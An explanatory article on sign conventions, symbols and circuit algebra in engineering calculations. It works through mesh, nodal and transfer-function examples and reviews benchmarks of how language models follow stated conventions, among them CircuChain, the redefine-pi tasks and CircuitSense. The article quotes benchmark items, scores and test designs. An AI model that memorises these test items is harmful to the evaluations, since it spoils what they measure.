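# Language models and notation-heavy engineering calculation: sign conventions, symbols and circuit algebra

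## What must a solver keep track of in a circuit calculation?

Circuit analysis means calculating the voltages and currents in an electrical network from the values of its components and the way they connect. It uses only a few physical laws, though the algebra can run for pages. It also depends on conventions that whoever sets the problem is free to choose, such as which way a current counts as positive, which end of a component carries the plus sign, and what a capital letter means. Students and engineers now give such problems to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives them. A model that can apply the physics and do the algebra may still get the answer wrong if it uses a convention inconsistently. These errors are easier to see in circuits than in most engineering problems, because a right answer is easy to check.

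### Arrows, polarities and Kirchhoff's laws

Current is the rate at which electric charge passes a point, in amperes (A). Voltage is the difference in energy per unit of charge between two points, in volts (V). To avoid naming both points every time, engineers choose one place in the circuit as ground, call its voltage zero and give all other voltages relative to it. A resistor of R ohms (Ω) that carries a current i has a voltage v = Ri across it, which is Ohm's law. The direction of a current is also a convention. Electropedia's *direction of electric current* (2002), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the direction of the net flow of positive charge, so the negatively charged electrons in a copper wire move in the opposite direction to the current.

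A solver can't be sure which way the current in a branch runs before calculating it, so they draw an arrow to set a reference direction. A negative result means that the current runs opposite to the arrow. For a voltage, the solver marks a plus and a minus instead of an arrow, or uses two subscripts, where v_ab is the voltage of point a relative to point b, so v_ab = −v_ba. Any choice of reference directions works as long as the solver keeps to it throughout the calculation. Many students try to choose their arrows so that every answer comes out positive, which Digilent's *Real Analog* (2012), an introductory circuits text, calls a waste of time.

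The current arrow and the polarity marks can each be drawn either way, but together they determine the sign in Ohm's law. The law is v = Ri only if the arrow enters the resistor at the end marked plus. If only one of the two is reversed, it becomes v = −Ri. The rule that the arrow enters at the plus mark is called the passive sign convention. Under it, the power p = vi is positive when an element absorbs power and negative when it supplies power. Digilent lists mistakes with these signs among beginners' most common errors. The international standard *Conventions concerning electric circuits* (IEC, 2018) sets rules for signs, reference directions and reference polarities, but whoever writes a problem still chooses which way its arrows point. *CircuChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested whether language models follow those choices.

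The equations come from Gustav Kirchhoff's two laws. A node is a place where components meet, together with all the bare wire attached to it. Under the current law, the currents entering a node add up to zero, counting currents that leave as negative, because charge cannot build up there. Under the voltage law, the voltage differences around any closed loop add up to zero, as the climbs and descents do on a walk that ends where it began.

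Both of Kirchhoff's laws are sums of signed terms, and a term that is subtracted can itself be negative. In one of Digilent's examples, a current of 4 A enters a node, and three arrows point out of it, labelled −1 A, 2 A and i. The sum of the entering currents is 4 − (−1) − 2 − i = 0, so i = 3 A. If the last arrow is reversed, i = −3 A. The current in the wire is the same in both versions, so an answer of "3 A" is incomplete without the arrow's direction.

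### One circuit, worked in full

The circuit below has two voltage sources, both with the plus terminal at the top, and three resistors. The node at the top centre is A, and the bottom wire is ground.

```
    ┌───[ 2 Ω ]───A───[ 2 Ω ]───┐
    │             │             │
   (+)            │            (+)
   10 V        [ 4 Ω ]         20 V
   (−)            │            (−)
    │             │             │
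    └─────────────0─────────────┘
```

Mesh analysis uses the voltage law to solve a circuit for its mesh currents. The solver imagines one current circulating in each window of the drawing, here i1 on the left and i2 on the right, and takes both as clockwise. The outer branches carry one mesh current each, but the 4 Ω branch belongs to both windows and carries a combination of the two. *Mesh Analysis*, a chapter of an open online textbook, finds that combination by checking whether each mesh current passes through the branch and, if it does, whether it runs with or against the branch's arrow. If the arrow in the 4 Ω branch points down, i1 runs with it and i2 runs against it, so the branch carries i1 − i2.

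Now walk clockwise around the left window from the bottom corner. The source raises the voltage by 10 V, the first resistor lowers it by 2i1, and the shared resistor lowers it by 4(i1 − i2):

10 − 2i1 − 4(i1 − i2) = 0, or 6i1 − 4i2 = 10.

Around the right window the walk goes up the shared branch, across the right-hand resistor and down through the 20 V source from plus to minus, which is a drop:

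−4(i2 − i1) − 2i2 − 20 = 0, or −4i1 + 6i2 = −20.

Adding three times the first equation to twice the second gives 10i1 = −10, so i1 = −1 A. Substituting this back gives i2 = −4 A. The negative signs mean that both currents run counterclockwise. The shared branch carries −1 − (−4) = 3 A downward, which puts node A at 4 × 3 = 12 V.

Nodal analysis reaches the same point from the other side. It solves for node voltages with the current law, and here only one voltage, V at node A, is unknown. The currents leaving A through the three branches add up to zero:

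(V − 10)/2 + V/4 + (V − 20)/2 = 0.

Multiplying by 4 gives 5V = 60, so V = 12 V. This calculation uses no mesh currents, so a solver who has to report i2 must still work it out from the branch current. 4 A flows from the 20 V source towards A, against the clockwise arrow, so i2 = −4 A.

The power balance confirms the minus sign on i1, which means that current flows into the plus terminal of the 10 V source. By the passive sign convention, the 10 V source has p = 10 × 1 = 10 W, so it absorbs power, as a charging battery does. The 20 V source has p = 20 × (−4) = −80 W, so it supplies power. The resistors absorb 2, 36 and 32 W, and the five figures add up to zero.

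Suppose the problem instead defines the right-hand mesh current as counterclockwise, written i2′. Both i1 and i2′ now run down through the shared branch, so the branch carries i1 + i2′, and the equations become 6i1 + 4i2′ = 10 and 4i1 + 6i2′ = 20. The solution is i1 = −1 A and i2′ = +4 A. Changing the reference direction leaves node A at 12 V and does not change the power dissipated in any resistor.

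Teaching materials differ on which choice of current directions is easier to work with. In *Solving Circuits by Mesh Analysis*, a set of university course slides, Guan writes the current in every shared branch of a three-mesh circuit as a difference, such as i1 − i2. The collected equations then follow a regular pattern, in which each mesh current has a positive coefficient in its own equation and a negative or zero coefficient in the others. *Mesh Analysis* uses this pattern as a shortcut for filling in the numbers directly, which works only if all the mesh currents circulate in the same direction. The teaching site All About Circuits prefers loops whose currents run the same way through the shared component, so the current there is a sum.

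The example on All About Circuits closely resembles the circuit above, with 28 V and 7 V sources and resistors of 4, 2 and 1 Ω. The equations 6I1 + 2I2 = 28 and 2I1 + 3I2 = 7 give I1 = 5 A and I2 = −1 A. The example then reverses the arrow for I2, takes its value as +1 A, and computes the shared current as I1 − I2 = 4 A. Each step is correct, but I2 changes meaning partway through, and anyone who combines the old value of −1 A with the new formula gets 6 A. The next lines contain an actual error, an R1 where R2 belongs, though the number beside it is correct. Readers complain in the comments that the text and the figures give different current directions.

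### What one wrong sign does

The effect of a sign error depends on where it occurs. A solver may define both currents as clockwise, correctly calculate i2 = −4 A, and then report 4 A because a negative current looks odd. This is purely a convention error. The magnitude is right but the sign contradicts the declared direction, so anyone who knows that direction can easily correct the answer.

An early slip is harder to recognise. Suppose the right mesh current is declared counterclockwise, but the solver writes the shared current as a difference out of habit. The equations are then 6i1 − 4i2′ = 10 and −4i1 + 6i2′ = 20, and their solution is 7 A and 8 A, which doesn't resemble the correct −1 A and 4 A. If the solver makes this mistake only in the equation for the right mesh, the result is different again.

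| Right mesh current | Shared current in the equations | Left mesh | Right mesh | Voltage of A, by the left and right branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise | difference (correct) | −1 A | −4 A | 12 V and 12 V |
| counterclockwise | sum (correct) | −1 A | +4 A | 12 V and 12 V |
| counterclockwise | difference in both equations (wrong) | 7 A | 8 A | −4 V and 4 V |
| counterclockwise | difference in the right equation only (wrong) | −0.38 A | 3.08 A | 10.8 V and 13.8 V |

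The algebra in the two wrong rows is correct, so substituting 7 and 8 back into their equations reveals no error. These values are the correct clockwise currents for the same circuit with the 20 V source reversed. The solver can find the mistake only by going back to the original drawing. Node A can have only one voltage, but the left branch gives 10 − 2 × 7 = −4 V and the right branch gives 20 − 2 × 8 = 4 V.

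A grader who sees only the final numbers would probably attribute 7 A and 8 A to bad physics or bad algebra, when the cause was a misread arrow. The grader has to read the equations to tell these errors apart.

### Letters that carry meaning

In electronics the case of a letter is a convention as well. A transistor amplifier runs on a steady current with a small varying signal on top. For the current at the transistor's terminal called the collector, I_C is the steady part, i_c the varying part and i_C the total:

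i_C = I_C + i_c.

If the steady current is 2 mA and the signal swings by 0.1 mA either way, the total current i_C moves between 1.9 and 2.1 mA. *Small Signal Circuits*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Agarwal and Lang (2007), uses the same pattern for voltages. A repeated capital subscript, as in V_CC, marks a power supply. Brown University's *Small Signals and Algebraic Notation* includes a table of these rules because its author found that students frequently miss the idea.

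Confusing the symbols for steady current (I_D) and signal current (i_d) can change a result by a large factor. The Brown University handout includes the formula r_d = nkT/(qI_D) for a diode's resistance to a small signal, where kT/q is about 26 mV at room temperature and n is a constant near 1. With a steady current of 1 mA, the resistance is about 26 Ω. Mistakenly using a signal current of 0.01 mA gives 2,600 Ω.

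Alternating-current calculations use phasors, complex numbers that record the size and phase angle of a sine wave. The size is usually given as either the peak value or the rms (root mean square) value, which is the peak divided by √2. University of Central Florida's *Alternating-Current Circuits* gives the average power in a resistor as half the product of the peak voltage and current, or the product of their rms values. The 110 V of an American outlet is an rms value, so a 10 Ω heater plugged into it draws 1,210 W. A solver who mistakes 110 V for the peak will get 605 W.

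A phasor's symbol alone may not show whether its magnitude is a peak or an rms value. PrattWiki's *Phasors*, a page from Duke University's engineering school, uses peak values unless a subscript marks them as rms, and notes that one textbook marks rms phasors with a tilde instead. The page also omits a small mark in one formula. It correctly gives complex power, whose real part is the average power, as V_rms · I_rms*, where the star reverses the sign of the current's angle, but then equates this with V_max · I_max/2, without the star. For a voltage of 10 V peak at +30° and a current of 2 A peak at −30°, the average power is 5 W with the star and 10 W without it.

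Then there is s. In the study of filters and control systems, s stands for complex frequency, and its use is that it turns differential equations into algebra: a capacitor of C farads enters the equations like a resistor of 1/(sC), an inductor of L henries like one of sL. A resistor R followed by a capacitor C to ground has the transfer function, the ratio of output to input,

H(s) = 1/(1 + sRC).

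For a steady sine wave, s becomes jω, where ω is 2π times the frequency and j is the square root of −1 (engineers use i for current). If the plus sign in H = 1/(1 + sRC) is mistakenly changed to a minus, the magnitude of H stays the same at every frequency, so a plot of the gain looks normal. But 1/(1 − sRC) describes a system whose output can grow without limit instead of settling. The letter s also has other meanings on the same page. As a subscript, it often means "source" or "signal"; after a number, it means seconds; and a capital S is the siemens, the unit of conductance.

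### How a language model writes a calculation

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a minus sign. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token.

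In an equation that begins "6i1", the plus or minus that follows is one such pick, and everything after it builds on it. The model can correct a mistake only by writing further text that overrides the earlier line. The declaration that i2′ runs counterclockwise is in the problem statement, perhaps several hundred tokens back. The model keeps no separate record of it, so it has to apply the declaration again each time the shared branch comes up.

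A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. The extra text gives it room to set up the equations, solve them, substitute the results back into the circuit, and start again if they give two different voltages for node A. Testing is needed to find out whether a particular model does this.

A tool call takes part of the work out of the model's hands. The model writes a request in a fixed format, a separate program carries it out, and the result goes into the text, from which the model continues. The request might be a few lines of code for SymPy, a computer algebra system that manipulates formulas by exact rules. It might also be a netlist for a SPICE simulator, a program that computes voltages and currents numerically. A netlist is a description of a circuit in text, with one line for each element. The manual of Ngspice, a free simulator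 of this kind, explains the line "R3 vcc intc 10k" piece by piece: a resistor named R3, the two nodes it connects, and its value. After a title line, the two-mesh circuit needs five such lines:

```
two-mesh example
V1 p 0 10
R1 p A 2
R2 A 0 4
R3 A q 2
V2 q 0 20
```

Node 0 is ground, as in the netlists of GNU's circuit simulator. Netlists suit language models because they are already text. A vision-language model, which also accepts images, can start from the drawing, but it must then read the arrows and polarity marks correctly too.

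The netlist format has its own conventions. The suffix for a million is "meg", because "m" means a thousandth, whereas ordinary engineering notation uses a capital M for a million. The order of the two nodes also matters. For a voltage source, positive current runs from the plus node through the source to the minus node, according to University of Toronto's *Element Cards*. A netlist has no line for a mesh current. Only the problem statement gives the direction of i2, so the model must convert the simulator's results to that direction. With an algebra system, the model must instead get the equations right beforehand. Given 6i1 − 4i2′ = 10 and −4i1 + 6i2′ = 20, SymPy returns i1 = 7 and i2′ = 8, with no error message.

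## Do models obey a sign convention they are given?

To distinguish ignored conventions from bad physics or bad algebra, a tester has to state a convention in the problem and check whether the answer follows it. Ravishankara designed the CircuChain benchmark, released in February 2026, to separate competence (setting up and solving the right equations) from compliance (following the conventions and method the problem prescribes).

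Ravishankara concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at following sign conventions, and that the most capable may break them most often. If so, better models could bring more sign errors into engineering work. CircuChain shows some capable models breaking conventions, but it gives little evidence that their capability is the cause.

### The test and its scores

CircuChain has five types of direct-current circuit and describes them all in text, so no model can fail by misreading a drawing. One type is a two-mesh circuit with opposing sources, the same layout as the example that gave −1 A and −4 A. The others are a three-loop circuit with a source shared between loops, a Wheatstone bridge (two pairs of resistors with a branch joining their midpoints), a ladder of repeated stages, and a circuit with a dependent source, whose voltage is a multiple of another voltage in the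 circuit. Each type has ten instances, and each model attempted every instance twice, once using mesh analysis and once using nodal analysis, for a total of 100 tasks.

Every prompt told the models to take mesh currents as clockwise unless the problem specified otherwise, measure node voltages relative to the declared ground, and use the passive sign convention. The models ran at temperature zero or the nearest equivalent and had to return named numbers, typically three mesh currents and two node voltages. A task counted as solved only if every number was right within a small tolerance, so one wrong sign failed the task. The reference values came from ngspice and a separate Python solver, which had to agree.

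GPT-5 then gave each failed answer exactly one label: wrong sign with the right magnitude, wrong method, wrong equations, wrong arithmetic, or invented or unfinished work. Wrong signs and wrong methods count as compliance errors, and the rest count as competence errors.

| Model | Correct | Mesh tasks | Nodal tasks | Compliance errors | Competence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 72% | 34% | 0% |
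| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 62% | 68% | 7% | 28% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 64% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 96% |

With 100 tasks per model, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 perform about equally, with 95% confidence intervals of 56% to 75% and 55% to 74% respectively. Both models came out in the second half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

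Results differed widely between circuits. GPT-5 solved all 20 ladder tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19, but they solved only 6 and 10 of the two-mesh tasks, respectively. This suggests that long algebra is not the main obstacle, because the two-mesh circuit has only two unknown currents, while a ladder has more equations to keep consistent. The two-mesh circuit and the Wheatstone bridge account for 24 of GPT-5's 34 failures. In both, the direction of a current depends on the component values and is hard to guess from the layout.

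### Do stronger models obey less?

The two weakest models have the fewest sign errors in the table, with one each. But an answer counted as a sign error only if its magnitude was right. GPT-4o failed 90 of its 100 tasks, 89 of them through wrong equations, wrong arithmetic or unfinished work, so few of its answers could have counted as sign errors.

It is fairer to exclude the competence errors and compare the share of remaining answers that broke a convention or a method rule. That share is 1 of 11 (9%) for GPT-4o, 7 of 72 (10%) for Claude Opus 4.5, 31 of 88 (35%) for o4-mini and 34 of 100 (34%) for GPT-5. GPT-4o mini has only four remaining answers, too few to use, and GPT-4o's 11 are not many either. Still, the trend with model strength disappears. Claude Opus 4.5 is as capable as GPT-5 on this test but breaks the rules far less often, while o4-mini is weaker than both and breaks them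 about as often as GPT-5. The two models with high rates are both OpenAI reasoning models, but five models are too few to say why their rates are higher.

Better models make fewer sign errors when no sign convention is declared. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) draws on a test of matrix calculations in which ten models made 270 sign errors in total. Four lower-tier models made 221 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none.

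### What the traps change

About half of CircuChain's tasks are what Ravishankara calls Traps, meant to catch a model that follows a familiar solution pattern when the prompt requires something else. In the introduction, Traps are problems with inverted current directions, polarity assignments or node labels. But in the methods section, a Trap changes the strength or orientation of the sources, the ratio of the resistors or the gain of a dependent source, and keeps the declared conventions the same.

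In the two-mesh example, the clockwise mesh currents are −1 A and −4 A with the 20 V source on the right, but 2.2 A and 0.8 A with a 4 V source in its place. Going from 4 V to 20 V turns an ordinary problem into a Trap, though both versions specify clockwise currents. A model that reports +4 A for the 20 V version has got the sign of a negative answer wrong. This doesn't show that it would refuse to use an unusual direction, because it wasn't given one. Testing that would require reversing the declared direction without changing the circuit, which Ravishankara lists as future work.

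The Traps also made little measurable difference. GPT-5 solved 36 of 52 ordinary tasks (69.2%) and 30 of 48 Traps (62.5%). If both kinds were equally hard for GPT-5, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to +25 percentage points, and it should be wider because the mesh and nodal versions of one circuit are not independent trials. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the Traps (68.8%) than on the ordinary tasks (61.5%), a difference chance could also explain. GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 8 of 52 ordinary tasks to 2 of 48 Traps, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

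The judge attributed all of GPT-5's failures to compliance, so 16 of its compliance errors were on ordinary tasks and 18 were on Traps. Nearly half therefore occurred where the declared direction was the common textbook one and the circuit behaved as textbooks lead a solver to expect. Following the textbook out of habit would have given the right sign on those tasks.

It is also unclear how the ordinary and Trap items correspond. The abstract describes matched pairs, and according to a footnote there are 50 base circuits, each with an ordinary and a Trap variant, making 100 prompts. The methods section instead describes the 100 tasks as 50 instances posed by two methods. If the methods section is correct, the split of 52 and 48 tasks means 26 ordinary circuits and 24 Traps, which cannot be matched one to one. Without pairs, a difference in score may only mean that one set of circuits is harder.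 *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that compares reasoning about real and fictitious facts, avoids this problem by generating both versions of each item from one template, which keeps the document's structure and the question's logic the same.

### Who labelled the errors

GPT-5 labelled the other models' failures as well as its own, and classified none of its own as competence errors. It was given the problem, the model's derivation and the correct values, which helps, but a model that misreads an equation while solving a problem may misread it again while grading.

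As a check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled a random sample of 50 failures. It agreed with GPT-5 on the split between compliance and competence in 80% of cases (κ = 0.57, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Using all five labels, the two judges disagreed on 14 of the 50 cases, and 10 of those 14 disagreements were also about compliance versus competence. This is evidence against Ravishankara's claim that most disagreements lay between neighbouring sub-categories, such as setup and calculation errors, and so leave the main conclusion intact. The sample also provides little evidence about GPT-5's own failures, which made up 34 of the five models' 299, because a random 50 would include only about six of them.

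The labels are also hard to interpret because they depend on the final magnitude. In the two-mesh example, a misread arrow led to 7 A and 8 A. The equations and the magnitudes are both wrong, so this counts as a setup error under the rubric. But a solver who enters both voltage sources with the wrong polarity gets +1 A and +4 A, since reversing every source in such a circuit reverses every current. The magnitudes are right, so the error looks like a broken convention, although the equations describe a different circuit. Some of Claude Opus 4.5's 28 competence errors could therefore be early convention slips, and some of GPT-5's 34 compliance errors could be faulty equations. The published totals also combine wrong signs with wrong methods, so they don't show how many of the 34 were wrong signs.

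Some failures may be due to faults in the benchmark. When experts re-graded answers from six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they traced 63% of the error cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks' own materials. CircuChain's two solvers guard against wrong arithmetic in the reference values, but not against a problem text that leaves a polarity ambiguous, because both solvers work from the circuit as intended. GPT-5's perfect score on ladders and 6 out of 20 on a smaller circuit could be explained by either one ambiguous template or a real weakness with opposing sources. The benchmark's files include the raw answers, so anyone could read GPT-5's 14 failures on that circuit to find out which it is.

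### When the usual value wins

Ravishankara suggests, explicitly as an interpretation, that models absorb standard conventions from their training text and that these defaults can override a prompt asking for a less typical one. CircuChain can't test this because its prompts mostly ask for the standard conventions. Other researchers have tested the idea more directly by changing the meaning of something every model has seen many times.

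An early test of this question comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Xudong Shen's entry told a model to redefine π as 462 and asked for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the smallest model in every family did better than guessing, but in more than half of the families the largest model did no better than guessing. The proposed explanation was that larger models had learned a stronger prior that π begins with 3.

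*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew but recovered once they were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven tasks still showed a steady decline. These results cover models from 2022 and earlier and are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 19 newer models, using 15 constants and a range of units. They either assigned a constant a new value, such as π = 4.5, 500 or −10, or swapped it for another constant, as in "redefine π as Planck's constant". The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest asked for its first digit, the next for π times 3, and the hardest for the surface area of the Earth, where the model has to notice that the calculation uses π. The researchers counted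 how often a model "anchored", their term for giving the answer that would have been right without the redefinition.

Large models handled the direct cases well. When a constant had an absurd new value and the question was easy or intermediate, Llama 405B never reverted to the usual value in free-form answers. Large models had more trouble with swapped values and multi-step questions. The table below shows results out of 15 constants for the hardest combination, with free-form answers and no worked examples.

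| Model | Right before the redefinition | Reverted to the usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 11 |

Within each family, the larger models revert more. This is partly because a model can fall back on the usual answer only if it can work that answer out, which also explains GPT-4o's good record on CircuChain. Small models also refused more often. Refusals made up 56% of Llama 8B's wrong free-form answers without worked examples, averaged over the question levels, and about 1% of Llama 405B's. Stringli and colleagues define an anchored answer as one that was right before the redefinition, yet the last row gives Mistral Large 11 of them after only 8 right answers, so there is a problem with the count itself. Each cell also covers only 15 constants, so a difference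 of two or three answers means little. Newer models do not necessarily revert more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reverted on 6 of the 15 constants and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 9. Switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning changed little.

Some of the hardest questions have a debatable answer key. Redefining π does not change the surface area of the Earth, so a model that gives the real area is arguably correct. A redefined unit is closer to a sign convention, because it changes only how people write a quantity. One question sets 1 V equal to 500 mV and asks what current flows when a battery supplies 100,000 mV to a 20 Ω device. The answer is 10 A with the redefined volt (200 V) and 5 A with the usual one (100 V). Stringli and colleagues found the same pattern with model size when units were redefined, but less anchoring overall. They suggest that models were trained on fewer calculations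 that use these conversion factors than on calculations that use the constants.

### Reading a condition and then dropping it

A model can miss an unusual instruction, or notice it and still solve the usual problem. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two failures in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They changed a condition in competition mathematics problems and classic puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked, then compared reasoning models with closely related non-reasoning versions. A separate model judged from the opening of each answer whether the tested model had noticed the change.

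Qwen3-235B solved 43% of the modified problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with reasoning mode off and 21% with it on. Among answers in which the model had noticed the changed condition, the figures were 46% and 24%, so overlooking the instruction explains little of the loss. One puzzle about breeding rabbits stated that the rabbits were permanently infertile. The reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Other answers treated the unusual condition as a typo. A solver would make the same kind of mistake by changing a counterclockwise arrow to clockwise because mesh currents "always" run that way.

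Limiting the smaller Qwen3-32B to 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its score on the modified AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the originals from 73% to 29%. Long reasoning helped it solve the familiar problems, but also led it to revert to them when it was given the modified versions.

This is better evidence than CircuChain's that skill and obedience can diverge, because switching a mode on and off leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The result for o4-mini, the only reasoning model that both studies tested, fits this too. It solved 19% of the modified AIME problems, against 47% for GPT-4o, which is much weaker at mathematics. But the effect varies by maker. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same on the puzzles in both modes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 20 points on the puzzles but only 4 on the AIME problems, a drop within the margin of error. The set is also small,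 with 34 modified AIME problems and 50 from another mathematics benchmark, and none of them involves a sign convention.

### Models from 2026

Learned defaults still affected models released in the first half of 2026. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of invented worlds with different laws of motion or decay. The models had to infer the laws, put them in usable form and predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in one that follows Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in the most elaborate world. In that last world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but computed its size with a ratio from ordinary physics. A sign convention error in a circuit instead gets the direction wrong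 and the size right. The task is also harder than following a convention, because the models are never told the law.

A model's default can also partly override what it is given. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026), eight models estimated physical quantities from video using a scale supplied with the clip. All eight were most accurate at the usual scale, and for half of them a tenfold larger scale typically changed the answer only about fivefold.

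For models from the second half of 2026, the closest evidence comes from quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles, where sign conventions are as arbitrary as mesh directions. Physicists write the geometry of space and time with either one plus and three minus signs or the reverse, and the choice can flip the sign of a result, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems at graduate level or above. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 74, against 69 for GPT-5 and 43 for GPT-4o. Twelve models scored above 95%, or at most three errors each. The stronger models still sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem called for, but this now causes few errors on this test.

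The test is lenient about conventions, though. Liu and colleagues revised their problems after trial runs with Claude Sonnet 5, adding missing conventions such as the direction to follow around a contour. They also expected some correct answers to use a different convention from the reference solution. When SymPy could not confirm that an answer matched the reference, Claude Opus 5 decided whether the two were mathematically and physically equivalent. SymPy alone confirmed 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and the rest depended on Opus's judgement. An answer with sound physics but the wrong sign under the stated convention could therefore have passed.

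## At which step do symbolic derivations go wrong?

Engineers often want a formula instead of a number, because a formula shows how the output depends on each component. This formula is usually a transfer function. To derive one, a solver reads the diagram, replaces each component with its impedance (R, sL or 1/(sC)), and writes Kirchhoff's equations. The solver then eliminates every voltage and current except the input and output, and simplifies the result into a single fraction. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong formula that looks as tidy as the right one.

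### Two short derivations

The circuit below has two identical RC sections in a row.

```
Vin ───[ R ]───V1───[ R ]───Vout
               │             │
             [ C ]         [ C ]
               │             │
0 ─────────────┴─────────────┴──
```

The currents leaving V1 add up to zero, and so do those leaving Vout:

(V1 − Vin)/R + sC·V1 + (V1 − Vout)/R = 0

(Vout − V1)/R + sC·Vout = 0.

The lower equation gives V1 = (1 + sRC)Vout. Substituting this into the upper one gives

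Vout/Vin = 1/(R²C²s² + 3RCs + 1).

The middle term of the denominator should be 3sRC. Squaring the formula for one section, 1/(1 + sRC), gives 2sRC instead, because it ignores the current that the right-hand section draws from the left-hand one. At ω = 1/(RC), the true gain is 1/3, but squaring gives 1/2. The error is in the setup, since the squaring is correct algebra.

Sign errors matter more in feedback systems, where they can make a stable system appear unstable. A block diagram represents a system as boxes, each with a transfer function, connected through summing junctions that add or subtract signals. In a unity feedback loop, the output Y is subtracted unchanged from the input X, and a block G acts on the difference. So Y = G(X − Y), and Y/X = G/(1 + G). For G = 10/(s + 5), the result is 10/(s + 15), and the output dies away as e^(−15t) after a disturbance. A solver who adds the returning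 signal instead of subtracting it gets G/(1 − G) = 10/(s − 5), which describes an unstable system whose output grows as e^(5t).

Mason's gain formula covers diagrams with many loops:

H = (P₁Δ₁ + P₂Δ₂ + …)/Δ

Δ = 1 − (sum of all loop gains) + (sum of the products of every two loops that do not touch) − (the same for every three) + …

Each P is the product of the block gains along one path from input to output, and a loop gain is the product around one closed loop. Two loops touch if they share a signal. Each path's own Δ leaves out the loops that touch that path.

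Minus signs come from the summing junctions and from the alternating signs in Δ. In the unity feedback loop, the junction makes the loop gain −G, so Δ = 1 − (−G) = 1 + G. A solver who includes the minus sign in the loop gain but remembers the textbook denominator as "one plus the loop gain" gets 1 − G, the unstable answer.

The formula also explains the 3 in the RC circuit's transfer function. The circuit's signals form three loops, each with a gain of −1/(sRC), and the two outer loops are the only pair that do not touch. So Δ = 1 + 3/(sRC) + 1/(sRC)², which gives the same transfer function as before. The middle loop represents the current that the right-hand section draws, and leaving it out changes the 3 to a 2.

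Designers of AI tools guard against sign errors during setup. *LLM-Assisted Op-Amp Behavioral-Level Design via Agentic Human-Mimicking Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that derives an amplifier's transfer function from a netlist. Its instructions require it to note whether each amplifier stage inverts the signal before writing any equations.

### Marking a formula

*CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested eight vision-language models on 8,006 circuit problems. Of these, 2,986 came from textbooks, university courses and similar sources. A program generated the other 5,020 by placing components at random on a grid or by connecting blocks into a feedback system, so no model could have seen their answers in a textbook. Software also derived the correct formula for each generated problem.

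Marking formulas is harder than marking numbers, because one function can take many forms. In one published example the reference answer is

(R1·s/D)/(s − 1/(C1·D)), with D = R1·x1 − R1 − R2,

where x1 is the gain of a dependent source. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote −s·R1·C1/(1 + s·C1(R1(1 − x1) + R2)). The two look unrelated, but multiplying out shows that they are equal. Another model gave the same expression without the leading minus sign and with x1 − 1 in place of 1 − x1, which is wrong.

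To tell such cases apart, Akbari and colleagues had SymPy subtract the model's answer from the reference and simplify the difference, which is zero if the answer is right. When simplification was too slow, they compared the two expressions at 100 random complex values of s.

SymPy can also fail to reduce the difference between two equivalent expressions to zero. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark of algebra problems without diagrams, used five complicated expressions that always equal 1, and SymPy could not reduce two of them to 1. The benchmark therefore accepts an answer if either simplification or substitution of random numbers confirms it. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026), three language models vote on every answer that SymPy rejects.

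None of these methods can determine whether a letter stands for the same thing in the model's answer as in the reference, which matters for CircuitSense's scores.

### From textbook problems to generated circuits

Akbari and colleagues tested the models on textbook analysis problems with answer options, the same problems without options, and the generated problems. All the models are from 2025 or earlier and ran at a temperature of 0.1.

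| Model | Textbook, multiple choice | Textbook, open-ended | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.71% | 70.32% | 19.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.67% | 34.76% | 6.29% |
| GPT-4o | 45.07% | 22.84% | 4.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 34.90% | 22.85% | 4.96% |
| GLM-4.5V | 22.42% | 28.83% | 4.09% |

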